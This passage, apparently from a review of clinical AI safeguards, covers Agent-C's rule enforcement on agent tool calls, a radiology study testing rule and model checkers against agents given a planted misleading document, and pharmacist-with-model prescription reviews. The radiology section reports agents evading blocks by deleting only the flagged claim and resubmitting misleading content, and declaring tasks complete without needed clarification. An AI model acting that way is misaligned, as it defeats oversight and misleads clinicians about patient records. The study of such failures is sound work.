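| Model with drug database | 26 | 9 |

The model found only one more problem than the rules but raised far fewer false alarms. The rules found none of the risks for special populations, such as patients with poor kidney function. Zhu and colleagues explain that such details are often in free-text notes, which the rules can't process. The model had trouble judging whether a drug suited the diagnosis. For instance, it flagged salt solution that nurses use to dissolve other drugs, because the package insert doesn't list that use.

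The comparison favours the model, since the same pharmacist produced the answer key in a second review, this time using the model's database. Zhu and colleagues also didn't report how many problems the rules and the model would catch together. That number matters more for a hospital that already has a rule-based system and is deciding whether to add a model.

### Enforcing the order of steps while an agent acts

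A rule can also prevent a violation. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call before the agent carries it out. A rule might require an agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening an order. When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls, τ, and uses a logic solver to test whether

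τ ∧ Ψ

can still be true, where Ψ is the rule. If it can't, the agent has to generate a different call. Unlike the monitors that rely on a model to label each step, Agent-C reads the tool calls and stored data directly.

On ordinary retail tasks, Agent-C did better than a guardrail model that read the same policy in English. The agent in this comparison was Qwen3 32B:

| Safeguard | Tasks without a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
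|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 26% |
| DynaGuard (guardrail model) | 77% | 10% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53% |

The guardrail model prevented many violations but also stopped the agent from finishing most of its tasks. Stronger agents need fixed rules less, though GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still broke the policy in about 30% of airline tasks when nothing enforced it. Agent-C increased Qwen3 32B's running time by 44%.

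The 100% is by design, because Agent-C allows only calls that comply with the written rules. In a clinic, it could block a warfarin renewal until a clotting test was on record, but it couldn't check whether the result justified the renewal unless someone had written a rule for that too. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft the retail rules from the written policy, and an agent did as well with those rules as with the handwritten ones. They didn't test any medical tasks.

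### A model checker on top of rules in radiology

Ghafouri measured how many planted faults a checker detects. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) measured how many serious errors remain when agents make their own mistakes and a safeguard can block them.

The team wrote 48 synthetic cases in which an agent had to record who had been told about a finding, draft the radiology section for a cancer team meeting or update the status of a follow-up examination. In a second version of 43 cases, one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that puts a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Six general-purpose agents worked through all 91 versions with each of three safeguards, which gave 1,638 runs:

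- **Permissions only:** the system checked access rights and the format of each entry.
- **Rules:** 11 further rules checked, for example, that a cited report was current and belonged to the right patient and examination.
- **Rules and a model:** Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose model, also compared each proposed entry with all the documents the agent could open.

An agent could revise a blocked entry twice. The table shows the share of runs with at least one serious error, such as recording a finding on the wrong side when treatment depends on the side.

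| Safeguard | All runs | Consistent documents | Misleading document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 14.9% | 25.0% |
| Rules | 16.7% | 11.5% | 21.6% |
| Rules and a model | 13.2% | 8.3% | 17.4% |

Adding the model to the rules lowered the share of runs with a serious error by 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.3), an effect that is small but probably real. The rules alone lowered the share by 2.8 points, but the interval runs from a reduction of 6.1 to an increase of 0.5, so they may have had no effect. Together, the rules and the model lowered the share by 6.2 points (3.0 to 9.5), about a third of the original errors.

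These estimates average over the six agents, an analysis the team hadn't planned in advance. When each agent is taken separately, every interval includes zero. The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With permissions only, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3.

Many of the remaining errors came from documents that looked trustworthy. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the runs that contained one, whether or not they went on to make a serious error, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements in those runs cited it. A rule can confirm that a transfer letter exists and concerns the correct patient, but not that it names the correct side. The model checker could read the conflicting documents, but it still had to recognise which one to believe. In Ghafouri's test, by contrast, the record was reliable and only the agent's use of it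 was wrong.

Using a more capable checker did not clearly reduce serious errors. When the team replaced Gemma with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents, serious errors rose by 2.1 points, but the interval ran from a 4.3-point reduction to an 8.4-point increase, so a modest benefit is still possible.

Blocking an entry also doesn't ensure that the agent corrects it properly. In 24% of the runs where a safeguard rightly blocked something, a serious error remained at the end. Sometimes the agent removed only the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content. More than half of the serious violations (55%) arose when the agent reported the task as complete, in some cases without asking for a clarification that the case required. Failing to ask is an omission, and the judges of clinical notes in Fox and colleagues' study also found omissions hard to detect.

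The extra protection came with many unnecessary blocks. Only 36% of blocks were justified with rules alone, and 32% with rules and the model. A single rule, which rejected any claim about a status that had no defined check, caused half of the rules' unnecessary blocks. Adding the model spared roughly 19 of 546 runs a serious error but raised the number of unnecessary blocks from 125 to 404, or about 15 more for each run spared. The agents completed about as many tasks correctly as before because they could revise their entries. The blocks would be a much greater burden if a radiologist had to deal with every one.

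### Pharmacists working with a model

A human reviewer can correct a model by dismissing its false alarms or by finding errors it missed. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) give some evidence of both in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*. They wrote 40 fictional patient cases from 16 medical and surgical specialties, with 91 prescribing errors based on real ones from a Singapore hospital. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model that is now old. An error counted as found only if it came with an acceptable correction.

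| Reviewer | Errors found | Serious errors found | Share of reported errors that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 51% | 52% | 35% |
| Pharmacist alone | 46% | About 44% | 52% |
| Pharmacist with model | 61% | 66% | 57% |

Pharmacists working with the model found more errors than pharmacists or the model alone, and a larger share of the errors they reported were real. Of the 29 errors that could cause serious harm, they caught about four more than the model alone. But the overall differences between the three approaches were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and pharmacists working with the model still missed a third of the serious errors.

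The model also seems to have misled the pharmacists about doses. They found 43% of dosing errors with its help, compared with 52% without it. Ong and colleagues point out that recommended doses differ between countries and hospitals, and the model's general training data may not match local practice. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the hospital's own drug guidance didn't improve its overall result, although it helped the other four models tested. The study doesn't report whether the model saved time.

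Drug information helped more in a study of simpler prescriptions. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3 14B, a general-purpose model, on a Shanghai hospital's own computers. For each drug on a prescription, a program used the drug's code to find the official package insert and added the relevant sections to the prompt. This reduced the share of prescriptions on which the model made a false statement from 19.7% to 4.7%, without fine-tuning.

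Two junior pharmacists then reviewed 213 real outpatient prescriptions, 62 of which contained an error. One pharmacist reviewed each prescription alone, and the other reviewed it with the model's warnings. The last column is calculated for a clinic where 5% of prescriptions contain an error.

| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 62) | False alarms (of 151) | Share of warnings that would be real at 5% |
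|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 (55%) | 9 (6.0%) | 33% |
| Model alone | 62 (100%) | 15 (9.9%) | 35% |
| Pharmacist with model | 61 (98%) | 5 (3.3%) | 61% |

The pharmacists dismissed 10 of the model's 15 false alarms, but also one real warning. Average review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes per prescription. This doesn't include the model's running time of 15 to 30 seconds per prescription, as the hospital ran it beforehand.

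The pharmacists caught 5 of the 11 dosing errors alone and all 11 with the model, whereas in Ong's study the detection of dosing errors had worsened with the model. One likely reason is that the model was given the official dose range. The cases were also much simpler, with a median of two drugs per prescription, compared with 13 medication orders per patient in Ong's Singapore study.

The sample contained no confirmed drug interactions or contraindications, so the model's perfect sensitivity doesn't show that it can detect them. Even with the package inserts, it still made ten false statements, eight of them about interactions. Both pharmacists had only one or two years' experience, and more senior ones might gain less.

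The study also can't show whether a pharmacist would find what the model misses, because the model missed nothing. The model had already flagged every prescription that the pharmacists flagged when working with it. The results would look the same if the pharmacists had started to rely on its warnings. Liu and colleagues see such reliance as a real risk, because much of the time saved came from pharmacists concentrating on flagged prescriptions. They recommend that hospitals regularly audit prescriptions the model has passed.
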